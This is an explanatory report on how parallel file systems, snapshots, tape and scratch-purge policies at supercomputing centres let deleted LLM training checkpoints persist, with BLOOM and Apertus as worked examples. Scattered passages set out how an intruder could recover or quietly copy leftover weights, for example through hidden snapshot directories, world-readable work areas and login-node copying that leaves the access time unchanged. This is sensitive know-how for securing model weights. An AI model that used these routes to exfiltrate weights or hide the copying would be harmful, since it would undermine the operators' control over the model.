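# How supercomputer storage keeps deleted model checkpoints: purges, snapshots, tape and node-local drives

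## What happens when a checkpoint is deleted

A checkpoint is a saved state of a training run. Training a large language model occupies thousands of processors for weeks or months, and some of them fail. The training software therefore saves checkpoints at intervals and restarts from the latest one after a failure. Supercomputing centres and large training clusters spread these checkpoints over several layers of storage: drives inside the compute nodes, a large shared file system, snapshots of that file system, and tape. Deleting a checkpoint usually removes one reference to the data, typically a file name. The data can stay readable on another layer for hours or months, and the leftover copy works as well as the original.

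Checkpoints are routinely deleted because they are large and frequent. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the MLPerf benchmarks, uses a rule of thumb of about 20 saves between expected failures. For a cluster of 16,000 accelerators (the processors, mostly GPUs, that do the training), that comes to 155 checkpoints a day, or one every 9.3 minutes. A checkpoint of the 405-billion-parameter model in its benchmark takes up 5.29 TB, so a run on that schedule would write about 820 TB a day.

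### What a checkpoint holds

The valuable part of a checkpoint is the weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does. Training software normally holds more than one copy of them. The processors compute with 16-bit numbers, which are fast and compact, but many of the adjustments are so small that they would be lost to 16-bit rounding. The optimizer, the algorithm that makes the adjustments, therefore works on a separate 32-bit "master" copy. The optimizer is usually Adam or a variant of it. For every weight, Adam also keeps a running average of recent gradients (which way and how strongly the weight should move), called the first moment, and a running average of their squares, called the second moment.

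A 16-bit number takes 2 bytes and a 32-bit number takes 4, so the size of a full checkpoint follows by addition. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, count 2 bytes per parameter for the 16-bit weights and 12 for the master copy and the two moments. With P parameters, that is 2P + (4 + 4 + 4)P = 14P bytes. For a model with 70 billion parameters:

| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | Size at 70 billion parameters |
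|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 140 GB |
| 32-bit master weights | 4 | 280 GB |
| Adam's first moment | 4 | 280 GB |
| Adam's second moment | 4 | 280 GB |
| Total | 14 | 980 GB |

Published figures are close to this. MLCommons lists 912 GB for a 70-billion-parameter checkpoint, or 979 GB if it is counting in binary gigabytes of 2³⁰ bytes. *LLMTailor* (2026) puts a full checkpoint at at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model, which matches the ratio of 14 bytes per parameter to 2. Some checkpoints are smaller because they store less. Olmo-core, the training software behind the open Olmo models, leaves out the 16-bit weights because it can rebuild them from the master copy on loading. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) therefore reports 12 bytes per parameter, or 1,863 GiB (about 2 TB) for a model with 166.7 billion parameters. At that rate,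 the 70-billion-parameter checkpoint would be 840 GB.

An intruder needs only the 140 GB of weights to run the model. The optimizer's state is there so that training can resume smoothly; without it, according to *LLMTailor*, the updates can spike or turn noisy after a restart. *FlashNext-RL* (2026), an account of further training on a Qwen model, describes a full checkpoint of 923 GB for resuming training and about 225 GB of 16-bit weights for serving and evaluation. The ratio there is nearer four than seven, so 14 bytes per parameter is a rule of thumb. If a user deletes the 923 GB checkpoint but forgets the 225 GB export, an intruder who can reach the export can still run the model. Where a checkpoint contains no 16-bit copy, as with Olmo-core, the intruder can use the 32-bit master weights just as well, since they are only twice the size and trivial to round down.

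A smaller copy is also easier to move off-site. At one gigabyte per second, 140 GB transfers in under two and a half minutes and 980 GB in about sixteen.

A checkpoint usually consists of many files because each processor holds a piece of the model and the processors write their pieces in parallel. *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (2025) reports hundreds to thousands of files per checkpoint. Deleting the checkpoint means deleting each file separately, so some files may survive and leave a partial copy. Someone who recovers nine tenths of the weight files has most of the weights, but to get a working model would need at least to train it further to fill the gaps.

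### How a parallel file system stores a file

One server would take too long to store a terabyte from thousands of processors, so large clusters use a parallel file system, which spreads each file over many servers. Lustre, an open-source system, is the most widely used file system on the world's 500 fastest computers, according to Lustre Wiki's *Understanding Lustre Internals*. IBM Storage Scale, formerly GPFS, is the main commercial alternative discussed below.

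Lustre keeps names and data on different machines, which its operations manual calls metadata servers and object storage servers. Metadata servers manage file names, directories, permissions and the layout of each file. Object storage servers hold the contents on devices called storage targets. To read a checkpoint file, a compute node sends the path to a metadata server. The directory entry for that path contains a 128-bit identifier, which leads to the file's layout. The layout lists the data objects that make up the file and the targets that hold them. The compute node then reads directly from the storage servers.

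A file can have one data object or many. In an example on the Lustre Wiki, a file has three objects, each on a different target, and Lustre stripes the file across them in 1 MB pieces. The first three pieces go to the three targets in turn, and the fourth goes to the first target again. Each target holds only fragments of the file, and their order is not obvious without the layout.

The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) in Tennessee, home of the Frontier supercomputer, runs a Lustre file system called Orion with about 500 server nodes and 679 PB of disk capacity. By default, according to OLCF's *Data Storage and Transfers*, the first 256 KB of a file go to flash storage on the metadata side, data up to the 8 MB mark goes to a separate flash tier, and the rest goes to hard disks. A 20 GB piece of a checkpoint is therefore split across three kinds of device.

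Each Lustre target has its own local file system, either ldiskfs (a modified version of Linux's ext4) or ZFS. The local file system tracks which disk blocks are in use, so Lustre has finished deleting a file only when the local file systems on all the targets involved have freed the file's blocks.

### From the unlink call to free blocks

The ordinary delete command, `rm`, makes an unlink call. Unlink removes a file's name, and it frees the data only if nothing else refers to it. On Lustre the work runs roughly as follows:

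1. The compute node sends the request to a metadata server, which removes the name from its directory. If the file has another name elsewhere (a hard link), the process ends here and the data stays.
2. If a program on any node still has the file open, the metadata server moves the file to a hidden directory called PENDING, where it stays until the last program closes it.
3. The metadata server reads the layout and logs one record for each data object, in effect "remove object 1 from target 1".
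4. Each storage target destroys its object, and the local file system marks the blocks as free. Deletion is complete when the targets have confirmed every record in the log.

The Lustre Wiki's *Trash Can/Undelete HLD*, a design document, describes the PENDING directory. *Understanding Lustre Filesystem Internals*, a 2009 Oak Ridge report on the same wiki, describes the log. At that time, the compute node itself still contacted the storage targets. In *Metadata refinements*, an old design note on the wiki, the metadata server does this in the background instead.

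On Lustre, `rm` can return long before the data is gone. In April 2022 Einar Næss Jensen, who was testing Lustre on flash drives, deleted a set of benchmark files and found that the directory tree held 38 MB while the file system reported 3.9 TB in use. It took several hours for the two figures to match. Andreas Dilger (2022), Lustre's principal architect, replied on the mailing list that the metadata server responds to an unlink immediately and Lustre destroys the objects holding the file's data afterwards. A few huge objects might have been queued behind millions of small ones, though Dilger did not think deletion should take hours on flash.

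Sometimes the background deletion misses an object. In September 2021 an administrator reported files that were gone from the metadata server but still had objects on one storage target, while the other targets were deleting normally. Dilger (2021) suspected past damage to the metadata and advised that the objects were safe to remove by hand if no file in use referred to them. Objects like these stay until an administrator or a consistency check finds them.

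Other parallel file systems also delete in the background. Ceph, for example, marks a file as deleted and later removes the objects that store its data. According to its documentation, immediate deletion would take one message per object for each replica. With 4 MB objects and three replicas, a single 20 GB file would need 15,000 messages.

Storage Scale deletes a file in two stages, according to Sawdon (2020) in *Odd behaviour with regards to reported free space*, a thread on the users' mailing list. The user's command removes the name and lowers the link count. If the count is zero and no program has the file open, the file joins a queue, and a background thread frees its blocks unless a snapshot captures them. After a crash, the recovery code finds and restarts unfinished deletions. The discussion began with a user who had deleted files equal to about a tenth of a system's storage without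 any fall in reported usage. Jonathan Buzzard, an administrator at the University of Strathclyde, had seen this several times and attributed it to programs that still had the files open, in some cases a forgotten dead process on another node.

Deletion normally marks a checkpoint's blocks as free without erasing them, so even after it completes, the old contents remain on the disk until the file system writes something else there.

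### Four states of deletion

"Deleted" is too broad a term here, so this section distinguishes four states. A checkpoint can stay in any of the first three for a long time.

A file is *eligible for deletion* when a rule permits its removal but nobody has removed it yet. Many centres purge scratch, the large, fast, shared storage for temporary files, by running a program that deletes files unused for a set time. OLCF sets a purge period of 90 days on Orion, after which a file becomes "eligible for permanent deletion". OLCF gives the example of a file dated 2 October 2024, which becomes eligible on 1 January 2025. Until the purge program reaches that file, its name and contents are unchanged and the same people can read it. For storage that isn't purged, OLCF only "retains the right to delete" data 90 days after a project ends, and doesn't say when it will do so.

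A file is *removed from view* when its name has gone from its directory but something still leads to the data, such as a snapshot, an open program or an unfinished background deletion. For example, OLCF takes online backups of home directories at Oak Ridge every hour, day and week, and keeps the hourly ones for 24 hours and the daily ones for seven days. The backups are in a subdirectory called `.snapshot`, which does not appear in a directory listing, even one that includes hidden files. Anyone who types the subdirectory's name can, permissions allowing, copy a deleted file back out. Home directories are limited to 50 GB, which is too small for the 70-billion-parameter model but enough for an 8-billion-parameter one, whose 16-bit weights take 16 GB.

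Data is *no longer referenced* when no name, snapshot, open program or pending deletion leads to it, though the bits are still on the medium. This was true of the objects stranded on one target in 2021, and it is true of the data in a ZFS storage pool after an administrator destroys the pool. Lustre Wiki's *ZFS OSD Storage Basics* gives the command to recover a destroyed pool, a single import with the right option, which works provided that nothing has modified or overwritten the underlying drives. This recovery is easy because destroying a pool leaves its whole structure in place. Finding one deleted checkpoint among the free blocks of a busy scratch system is much harder because the pieces lie on many targets, the layout that ordered them may be gone, and other users' files are constantly taking the space.

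Data is *physically unrecoverable* when nobody can read it back, whatever access they have. This happens when new data overwrites it, or when someone destroys the medium or the only key to an encrypted copy.

These states apply to each copy of a checkpoint separately. One checkpoint can be overwritten on a node's drive, removed from view on scratch and intact on tape at the same time. How easily an intruder can recover it depends on the most accessible copy.

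### The storage layers and four questions

Copies multiply by design. A checkpoint starts in the memory of the GPUs and passes through the node's main memory and local drives to the parallel file system. Han and colleagues also place copies in the memory of a neighbouring node, and their system discards the copies in memory only once the corresponding full checkpoint is safe on remote storage. Memory loses its contents when a machine loses power. The layers that hold data for longer are these:

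- Drives in the compute nodes: flash storage inside the machine that runs the job. *FlashNext-RL* reports saving a full checkpoint there in about 70 seconds.
- Burst buffer: fast flash storage between the compute nodes and the parallel file system.
- Scratch on the parallel file system: the copy that most users see and delete, normally without a backup.
- Snapshots: read-only views of a file system at one moment, which prevent it from freeing the blocks they refer to.
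- Trash can: a holding area for deleted files before the system removes them for good, still under development for Lustre when Qian, Drokin and Dilger (2025), in *Lustre Trash Can Undelete (TCU)*, presented it.
- Tape: slow, cheap storage for long keeping, to which software may copy files from disk without any action by the user.

For each of these layers, the report asks what copy of the checkpoint remains, who can read it, what event ends it, and how long that takes. A software manual can establish only what is possible, for instance that a snapshot can hold a file for a year. Whether a centre keeps snapshots that long has to be checked in its own documentation, and centres differ a good deal in how much they publish.

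Who can read a checkpoint often depends on which directory it is in. On Orion, OLCF gives each project a work area that only the individual member can open by default, another for the whole project, and a third, World Work, that any user of the system can potentially read. If a checkpoint has been untouched in World Work for 91 days, the original file remains, and any user may be able to read it, until the purge program deletes it. But OLCF's rule counts reading a file as using it, so anyone who opens the checkpoint before then, including an intruder, restarts the 90-day period before it can be purged.

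## Checkpoints from two training runs on public supercomputers

Frontier AI companies publish little about how they store checkpoints, so this section draws on public supercomputing centres, which publish more. Two open language models trained on such machines show how many checkpoints a run can produce. BLOOM is a 176-billion-parameter model that BigScience, an international research collaboration, trained in 2022 on Jean Zay, a supercomputer at the French national computing centre IDRIS. Apertus is a pair of models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, that Swiss researchers trained on Alps, a supercomputer belonging to the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), and released in September 2025. Anyone can download the weights of both, so a leftover copy does no harm.

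### BLOOM on Jean Zay

The final BLOOM run lasted 117 days, from 11 March to 6 July 2022, according to Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model*. It used 384 GPUs, with 32 more in reserve. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* lists a full checkpoint at 2.3 TB and the 16-bit weights alone at 329 GB. The full checkpoint is about seven times the size of the weights, which matches the rule of thumb.

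BigScience saved its checkpoints to an IBM Storage Scale file system that it shared with Jean Zay's other users. Jean Zay's storage includes a scratch area, a work area and a tape-backed store. BigScience's engineers kept their code in the work area and wrote the run's logs to a directory on scratch called "checkpoints". The checkpoints very probably started out on scratch too.

BLOOM took about 95,000 training steps, each adjusting all the weights once, at an average of one step every 106 seconds. The total volume of checkpoints depends on how often the engineers saved. Saving every 100 steps, or about every three hours, would have produced 950 full checkpoints totaling 2.2 PB. Saving every 1,000 steps would have produced 95 checkpoints totaling about 220 TB.

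Teams also save often for reasons other than failures. In an earlier trial with a 13-billion-parameter model, the BigScience team saved every 10 steps for the first 100 steps and every 18 steps up to step 1,000. Those 61 checkpoints took up 24 TB, although the model had less than a tenth of BLOOM's parameters. The engineers moved each batch of checkpoints aside, keeping it at least for a while after the run that produced it had ended. They then restarted the training from the beginning with the same random seed and saved only every 1,500 steps.

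BigScience published some of BLOOM's intermediate checkpoints as well as the final model. A third-party catalogue entry, PromptLayer's *bloom-intermediate*, lists them as falling between steps 5,000 and 93,000 but does not give their number. Even one every 1,000 steps in that range would total only 89 sets of 16-bit weights, or 29 TB, about 1% of the 2.2 PB that saving every 100 steps would have produced.

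It is unclear what happened to the rest. The engineers may have deleted old checkpoints as they went, left them to be purged, or moved some to the tape-backed store. Deletion or a purge would probably have removed the data within months of the run, but a copy on tape could still exist.

### How many checkpoints Apertus produced

Apertus is better documented. *Apertus*, the project's technical report (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), lists 1.1 million training steps for the 70-billion-parameter model and 2.6 million for the smaller one, with a save every 250 steps. The larger model trained on up to 4,096 GPUs, and at that scale each GPU processed 723 tokens (word fragments) per second. Each step used 16.8 million tokens, so it took 5.7 seconds, and the saves came about 24 minutes apart.

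The team chose the interval with the Young–Daly formula, which balances the time spent on saving against the work lost in a crash. The best interval is roughly √(2CM), where C is how long a save holds up training and M is the average time between failures. If a save holds up training for 40 seconds and failures are seven hours apart on average, the formula gives √(2 × 40 × 25,200), or about 1,420 seconds (24 minutes). Hernández-Cano and colleagues put the actual delay at a few seconds and the time between failures at a few hours. With 5 seconds and three hours, the formula gives a save about every five and a half minutes, so the team could have justified even more checkpoints than it wrote. The delay was short because the software wrote saves in the background while training continued. Reducing the delay in this way tends to increase the number of checkpoints on disk.

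The size of an Apertus checkpoint has to be estimated. Swiss AI's *Megatron-LM*, the guide to the team's training software, lists 920 GB for a checkpoint of Llama 3 70B, a Meta model of the same size, and 105 GB for the 8-billion-parameter version. Both fit 14 bytes per parameter if the guide counts in binary gigabytes. But the Apertus team trained with AdEMAMix, a variant of Adam that keeps a second, longer running average of past gradients. If the software stores that average in 32 bits like the others, it adds 4 bytes per parameter, for a total of 18:

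| Model | Steps | Saves | Estimated size of one checkpoint | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 1.1 million | 4,400 | 1.26 TB | 5.5 PB |
| Apertus 8B | 2.6 million | 10,400 | 144 GB | 1.5 PB |

That makes nearly 15,000 checkpoints and 7 PB, or about 5.5 PB at 14 bytes per parameter. The estimate assumes the same interval for both models. It leaves out the later training on longer texts, the fine-tuning, and the extra checkpoint that each job saved shortly before its time limit.

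Swiss AI's *Apertus 70B 2509*, the download page for the larger model, offers intermediate checkpoints as branches of the same repository but doesn't list how many there are. The 16-bit weights take about 150 GB per checkpoint, so even a hundred published checkpoints would total 15 TB, or 0.3% of the estimated total for that model.

### Why the team could not simply keep everything

The checkpoints went to hard disks, while the training data, which the GPUs read in small pieces, went to flash. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes the hard-disk system, which CSCS calls Capstor, as having 100 PB of scratch capacity. In principle it had room for all 7 PB.

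The limits on individual users are much tighter. CSCS's *File Systems* lists a scratch quota of 150 TB and one million files and directories per user, with a two-week grace period. A sample printout there from May 2025, in the middle of the Apertus run, shows the same 150 TB limit. About two days of saving, or 119 checkpoints of 1.26 TB each, would fill that space. The run would reach the file limit at almost the same time. Swiss AI specifies two files per process, so with one process per GPU, a checkpoint from 4,096 GPUs has 8,192 files, and 122 checkpoints would have about a million.

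So either CSCS gave the team a much larger allowance or someone deleted old checkpoints every few days. A purge after 30 days would not have freed enough space by itself, because with a save every 24 minutes, about 1,800 checkpoints of the larger model, or 2.3 PB, would be on disk at any time.

According to Swiss AI, the training software has no feature for keeping only the last few checkpoints, so a separate script or a person has to delete the older ones. After each save, the software writes the number of the newest checkpoint to a small text file, and a restarted job loads that checkpoint. Older checkpoints stay in place and remain complete and readable, and a user can load one by changing the number in the file.

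The team also had reason to keep older checkpoints. Late in training it tried 8-bit arithmetic, which raised the speed by about 26%. After some 300 billion tokens the model's error rose sharply, so the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and continued in 16-bit. At 16.8 million tokens per step, 300 billion tokens is about 18,000 steps, or 71 saves. If the team had kept only the last ten checkpoints, it would have deleted the one it needed. The abandoned branch presumably left dozens of checkpoints, and it is unclear what happened to them.

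A full checkpoint can also be useful after the run. The team first planned to train on 9 trillion tokens and later extended this to 15 trillion. It could do this because its learning-rate schedule (the plan for how large each adjustment should be) did not fix the end point in advance. Hernández-Cano and colleagues mention the option of continuing pretraining later, and *apertus v1.5 8b text*, a third-party model page, describes a later version with 4 trillion more tokens of pretraining. The team therefore had a good reason to keep a full checkpoint, but the later version doesn't prove that it did, because the published weights would have been enough to start from.

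### What CSCS's rules do to a checkpoint

Capstor contains both scratch and a project store, with opposite rules. The project store is for data that a project wants to keep, and CSCS copies it to tape. CSCS's *Machine learning platform* recommends Capstor scratch for checkpoints and advises against writing to the project store directly from jobs. The present rules for the whole platform are these:

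| Area | Automatic deletion | Other copies |
|---|---|---|
| Capstor scratch (hard disk) | After 30 days without access | None |
| Iopsstor scratch (flash) | After 14 days without access | None |
| Ritom scratch (flash) | Rule not yet final | None |
| Project data cache (flash) | None | None |
| Project store (hard disk) | None; CSCS keeps the contents for three months after the project ends | Tape, up to three versions of each file |
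| Home directories | None; CSCS keeps the contents for three months after the user's last project ends | Daily snapshots for seven days |

On scratch, a daily process removes files that nobody has read or written within the retention period. Pretraining ended in early August 2025. If the 30-day rule applied then, any Apertus checkpoint left on Capstor scratch and not opened again would have been deleted by early September, around the time of the public release. When the file system is more than 80% full, CSCS staff start removing files sooner, without further notice. CSCS exempts certain hidden, system-created directories from the purge. A checkpoint in one of them would stay indefinitely, although CSCS forbids users to store data there to avoid the purge.

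Publishing a checkpoint restarts the countdown to its purge, because somebody has to read the file to convert it. Swiss AI describes a conversion in two stages. One script turns the saved pieces into an intermediate format and writes them to a new directory, and a second turns that into the format that Hugging Face's software uses. Unless the user cleans up, the original, the intermediate version and the export all remain on disk, and each contains the weights.

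A checkpoint in the project store lasts longer. Every 24 hours, the backup process copies new or changed files to tape. If a user writes and deletes a checkpoint between backups, it may never reach tape. Once a checkpoint is on tape, deleting it from disk leaves the tape copy in place, and CSCS gives no date for removing it. If a user reuses the same file names for each new checkpoint to save space, tape may still hold two older versions as well as the current one. To get a file back, the user sends the service desk its path and a date, and staff restore the latest backup from before that date. CSCS's sample request uses a scratch path, but scratch has no backup, so the example is probably careless.

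Each user has a separate scratch directory, but every member of a project can read and write the project store. Moving a checkpoint from scratch to the store removes the 30-day limit, adds a tape copy and gives the whole project access. The Apertus project used its store for training data, and Swiss AI asks contributors who want to archive a run's logs to move the log folder there. Any checkpoints in that folder move with the logs.

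Snapshots matter less here because CSCS provides them only for home directories, which have the same 50 GB limit as those at Oak Ridge. Only the weights of the smaller Apertus model would fit.

The project data cache is perhaps the easiest place to forget a copy, because it has no purge and CSCS leaves cleanup to the project. A large project can request up to 1 TB without special justification, which is too little for a full checkpoint of Apertus 70B at 18 bytes per parameter but enough for six copies of its 16-bit weights.

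These rules limit how long a copy can last in each area, but it is not clear which areas the Apertus checkpoints passed through after the first save. Nor is it clear how many of the 15,000 the team deleted by hand, how many the purge removed, or whether any reached tape. The fine-tuned versions are even harder to account for because several groups worked on them at once. Coles and colleagues say CSCS still needs to better manage the large numbers of checkpoints from this work, and they want to replace researchers' current ad hoc directory structures. Until then, a team that wants to delete every copy of a fine-tuned model has to search each member's scratch directories as well as the project's store and data cache.

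## Scratch purging at Oak Ridge and other centres

A team that never searches for its old checkpoints relies on the purge to remove them. OLCF's engineers have described how the 90-day purge on Orion works, and where it fails, in more detail than most centres have described theirs.

### What counts as use

Lustre records three timestamps for every file: the access time, when someone last read it; the modification time, when its contents last changed; and the change time, when its contents or metadata (such as the owner or permissions) last changed. A file on Orion counts as unused only if all three are more than 90 days old, according to *Data Management Practices on Large Multi-Tier Lustre Filesystems* (Frenza, Mohr and colleagues, 2026).

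One recent timestamp is therefore enough to protect a file. If a user changes the permissions on a year-old checkpoint without opening it, the change time updates and the checkpoint stays for at least another 90 days.

A file's change time helps prevent a purge from deleting it too early. Users and programs can set the access and modification times to any date, but the system sets the change time. Declerck's *Using Robinhood to Purge Data from Lustre File Systems* describes a case at the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in Berkeley, California. A user fetched an archive from storage and unpacked it with its original dates, and the next purge deleted the files because they appeared old. NERSC then began excluding files with a recent change time from purges.

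### How PoliMOR deletes a file

OLCF designed Orion for up to 10 billion files, and finding the old ones is most of the work. Robinhood, the leading open-source tool for the job, keeps a database of every file's metadata. George, Brumgard and colleagues (2023), in *PoliMOR*, rejected it because a database of that size would not fit in memory and could drift out of step with the file system. They wrote their own engine, PoliMOR, which keeps metadata only briefly. It consists of small programs, called agents, that exchange messages through queues:

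1. Scan agents walk through the directories and send a message about each file, with its path, size, owner and times.
2. Policy agents compare each message with the centre's rules. If the file is old enough, they put a purge request in another queue.
3. Purge agents take the requests, read each file's metadata again, and delete the file if it still qualifies.

The purge agents use plain `rm`, so a purged checkpoint goes through the same steps as one its owner deletes by hand. They remove only files and leave empty directories in case a later job needs them, so a folder named after a run and a training step can remain after its checkpoint is gone.

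The queues are short, about 10,000 messages each, and drop messages that get too old. If all the agents or all the queues fail, the messages disappear and an administrator has to restart the system. If a purge request is lost, the file remains until a later scan.

In *PoliMOR*, a talk to Lustre users, Brumgard (2024) reported that a full scan of Orion covered 3.62 billion files in 92 hours, or about 11,000 files per second, although the message servers locked up twice. George and colleagues estimate that about one file in 90 is eligible for purging at any time, which would be about 40 million files. OLCF tells users that the purge runs continuously and will delete a file on the day it passes the 90-day limit. At the 2024 speed, however, a file scanned an hour before it reached the limit would have waited nearly four days for the next scan.

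It is also unclear how strictly OLCF enforced the rule in Orion's early years. Parete-Koon and Hanley (2023), in *OLCF Storage and Orion Best Practices*, told users in May 2023 that Orion had a 90-day purge. A year later, Brumgard still listed putting PoliMOR into full production on Orion as the next step. OLCF may have used other tools in the meantime. Frenza (2025), in *Orion User Update 2025*, listed PoliMOR's purge agent among the remedies for a shortage of flash space at the start of 2025.

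### Why old files survive on Orion

To save time, the scan agents use a "lazy stat", a quick reading of a file's metadata that may be out of date. The purge agents take a full reading and leave the file alone if the times in the two readings differ. A file can therefore survive even when both readings put it well past 90 days. Frenza and colleagues had assumed that such mismatches would be rare, but found more than they expected.

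They give no counts, but Declerck does for NERSC's purge in early 2014, which checked each file against a database before deleting it. In January and February, each run skipped between 1,500 and 4,000 of several million files because of mismatches. On 30 March, the purge skipped about 125,000 files on each of two file systems, between 1% and 3% of the candidates. Declerck suspected that the settings were wrong.

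If mismatches affected files at random, they would leave only a small part of a checkpoint. At 2%, about 160 of the 8,192 files in an Apertus checkpoint would remain, and nobody can run a model with 2% of its weights. A whole checkpoint is more likely to survive when something affects all its files at once.

Restriping a file, which means changing how Lustre spreads it over its storage targets, alters its change time. OLCF's staff restripe files to move data from Orion's flash tier to the hard disks, which have nearly 60 times the capacity. By default, only the first few megabytes of a large file are on flash. But some software libraries choose their own layouts without regard to the tiers, and a training program that did the same could put entire checkpoints on flash. Frenza and colleagues name restriping as one of the biggest causes of mismatches, but they also found mismatches in old files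 that nobody had restriped.

If the new change time also counts towards the 90 days, the delay is longer. A checkpoint written on day 10 of a project and never used again would normally become eligible for purging on day 100, but if the staff restriped it on day 60, it would become eligible on day 150. Restriping also writes the contents to a new place and frees the old blocks without erasing them, so for a while the data may be on both the flash drives and the hard disks.

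When flash storage is more than 85% full, the staff look for the project that is probably responsible. If the project is less than 90 days old, they restripe its files, since there can be little to purge. If it is older and has no exemption, they first run a second copy of PoliMOR over it repeatedly until most of the old files are gone, then look for files to restripe. The repeated passes help because some mismatches disappear once the cached metadata is refreshed. The staff have no such reason to look at an old project that uses little flash, so its leftover checkpoints are left to the routine scans.

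In April 2026 the engineers planned to have the scan agents start reading metadata the standard way and the restriping script restore a file's original timestamps after moving it. The first change should remove many of the mismatches but would also increase the load on the file system.

OLCF can also protect whole directories deliberately, by granting an exemption from purging. It asks a project to state how much data it wants to keep, for how long, and how it plans to move the data off Lustre. A council reviews the requests every week, according to OLCF's policy guide. OLCF describes exemptions as short and temporary but sets no maximum length.

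After a project ends, files in its work areas remain under the normal 90-day purge rule, so a checkpoint that someone read on the last day can stay on Orion for another three months. Project members lose access to the compute nodes but can still log in to fetch data for 30 days. For projects with sensitive data, OLCF requires all data to be removed within 30 days. Until a file is deleted, employees and authorized vendor staff with administrator rights can read it, whatever its permissions.

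### Perlmutter: a minimum age and a fullness threshold

NERSC's current supercomputer, Perlmutter, has 44 PB of flash scratch, also on Lustre. According to NERSC's *Perlmutter Scratch*, the purge deletes only files that have not been accessed for at least eight weeks. It starts when file system usage passes a set level and stops once usage falls back below it. NERSC may raise the age limit above eight weeks so that the oldest files are deleted first.

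An unused checkpoint can therefore remain on Perlmutter indefinitely. If the file system stays below the threshold, NERSC deletes nothing, and even a two-year-old checkpoint is still readable. NERSC tells users to assume that a file may disappear at any time after eight weeks. That is sensible advice for keeping files safe, but users can't rely on the purge to delete a file they want gone.

NERSC had earlier tried this method, waiting to purge until a file system was about 80% full, but users were frustrated because they could not tell how long their files would last. By 2014 it had switched to purging every day, deleting files past a fixed age, which was 12 weeks in Declerck's example. A fixed age also makes deletion more predictable for a user who wants a checkpoint deleted.

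NERSC gives its users better records of purges than OLCF does. Each user's scratch directory contains a hidden folder, exempt from purging, with two kinds of list. One kind names the files that met the criteria for purging on a given date. NERSC warns that it may be incomplete, and the purge checks each file again before deleting it. The other kind names the files the purge deleted, with some metadata such as their age at the time.

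A team can use the list of deleted files to confirm that the purge removed a checkpoint, and on what date. The list also preserves the file names, from which an intruder may learn which models the team trained and what to look for in the archive. Parete-Koon and Hanley considered it usually infeasible to give Orion users even a list of files eligible for purging. Those users can check the directory to see whether the files are gone.

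### Purge rules at other centres

Some centres have a purge rule but do not carry it out. The operators of LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, tell users that they might switch on automatic cleaning of scratch if space runs short, with at least three months' notice. As of October 2025, they had not needed to, according to the course notes *Loading training data on LUMI* (2025). University of Virginia Research Computing's *Reinstatement of file purging of personal /scratch files on Afton and Rivanna* (2024) announced a 90-day purge from September 2024 and described it as the return of an established policy. Until then, users could not rely on the policy to delete old checkpoints.

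Where centres do purge scratch, the periods range from days to months. The shortest in this group is ten days, in the Texas Advanced Computing Center's *Scratch File System Purge Policy*. The Ohio Supercomputer Center shortened its period from 90 days to 60 in August 2025 because scratch was running short of space (*Scratch Filesystem Storage*, 2025). NeSI, New Zealand's national computing service, went from 120 days to 90 that November and scheduled the first deletions for 3 December (*Autodeletion of Scratch Filesystem*). The table also covers *Scratch File Purging*, from Purdue University's RCAC, and the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *Scratch purging policy*, which applies to several national clusters.

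| Centre | Period without use | What restarts the period | When deletion runs | Longest life of an unused file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACC | 10 days | Changing the file, or reading it on a compute node | No published schedule | No published limit |
| Ohio | 60 days | Any access | Weekly | About 67 days, or 127 with an exemption |
| Purdue | 60 days (30 on the Bell cluster) | Reading the file or changing its contents | "Regularly" | Slightly over the period |
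| NeSI | 90 days | Reading the file, or changing its contents or metadata | Every two weeks | About 104 days |
| Canada's Alliance | 60 days | Reading the file, or changing its contents or metadata | Monthly, on the 15th | 91 days |

The last column assumes that the purge runs on schedule and misses nothing. The Ohio figure is the 60 days plus a week, and a further 60 days for the one exemption the centre allows, which it does not renew. Ohio can also delete files early in an emergency, so these figures do not guarantee that a file will last.

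In Canada, an unused file can last up to 91 days, because the Alliance deletes files only once a month. At the end of each month, it looks for files that will be old enough to delete on the 15th of the next, and it emails their owners on the 1st and again on the 12th. At the end of the 15th, it deletes the files whose access and change times are both more than 60 days old. A checkpoint last used on 15 May is 61 days old on 15 July and is deleted then. One last used on 16 May is exactly 60 days old that day, so it stays until 15 August, when it is 91 days old. No unused file can last longer, because deletion dates are at most 31 days apart.

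At NeSI, files get extra time because of a two-week warning before deletion. According to NeSI's *Automatic Cleaning of Nobackup*, every two weeks staff list the files that are at least 76 days old, and delete them two weeks later. A file that just misses one list goes on the next at almost 90 days old, and NeSI deletes it at almost 104.

Nibi, one of Canada's newer clusters, doesn't purge files by age. University of Alberta's *Scratch purging policy*, a more recent version of the Canadian rules, sets a limit there of 1 TB per user, and files within that limit can stay indefinitely. The full 980 GB checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model just fits. A user can exceed the limit, up to 20 TB, for 60 days. After that, the user can't add new data but can still read existing files. Someone who has stopped working on the cluster may not notice, and could leave 20 TB of checkpoints there indefinitely.

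### Why a purge period is not a limit

All these figures apply to unused files. At most of the centres, as on Orion, one read restarts the period, so an evaluation script that loads an old checkpoint every month will keep it from being purged.

Centres try to stop users from exploiting this. TACC forbids changing access times to avoid the purge, Ohio may suspend the accounts of users who try it, and the Digital Research Alliance of Canada can detect mass updates. Purdue ignores changes to names and permissions, so changing a file's permissions, which works on Orion, fails there. None of these rules applies to ordinary reading.

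TACC is the most selective about which reads renew a file's access time. Reading a file on a compute node renews it, but reading it on a login node, the machine through which users connect, doesn't. TACC wants to distinguish routine copying from real use. A user can therefore copy a checkpoint elsewhere through a login node without postponing the deletion of the original. An intruder can do the same, and the access time won't reveal the copying.

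A checkpoint's files also age separately. According to the University of Alberta's page, some files in a collection can disappear before others because their ages differ slightly. This can help an intruder. Some training software saves the weights and the optimizer state in separate files. If a colleague loads only the weights to test the model, the purge later deletes the optimizer state and leaves the weights.

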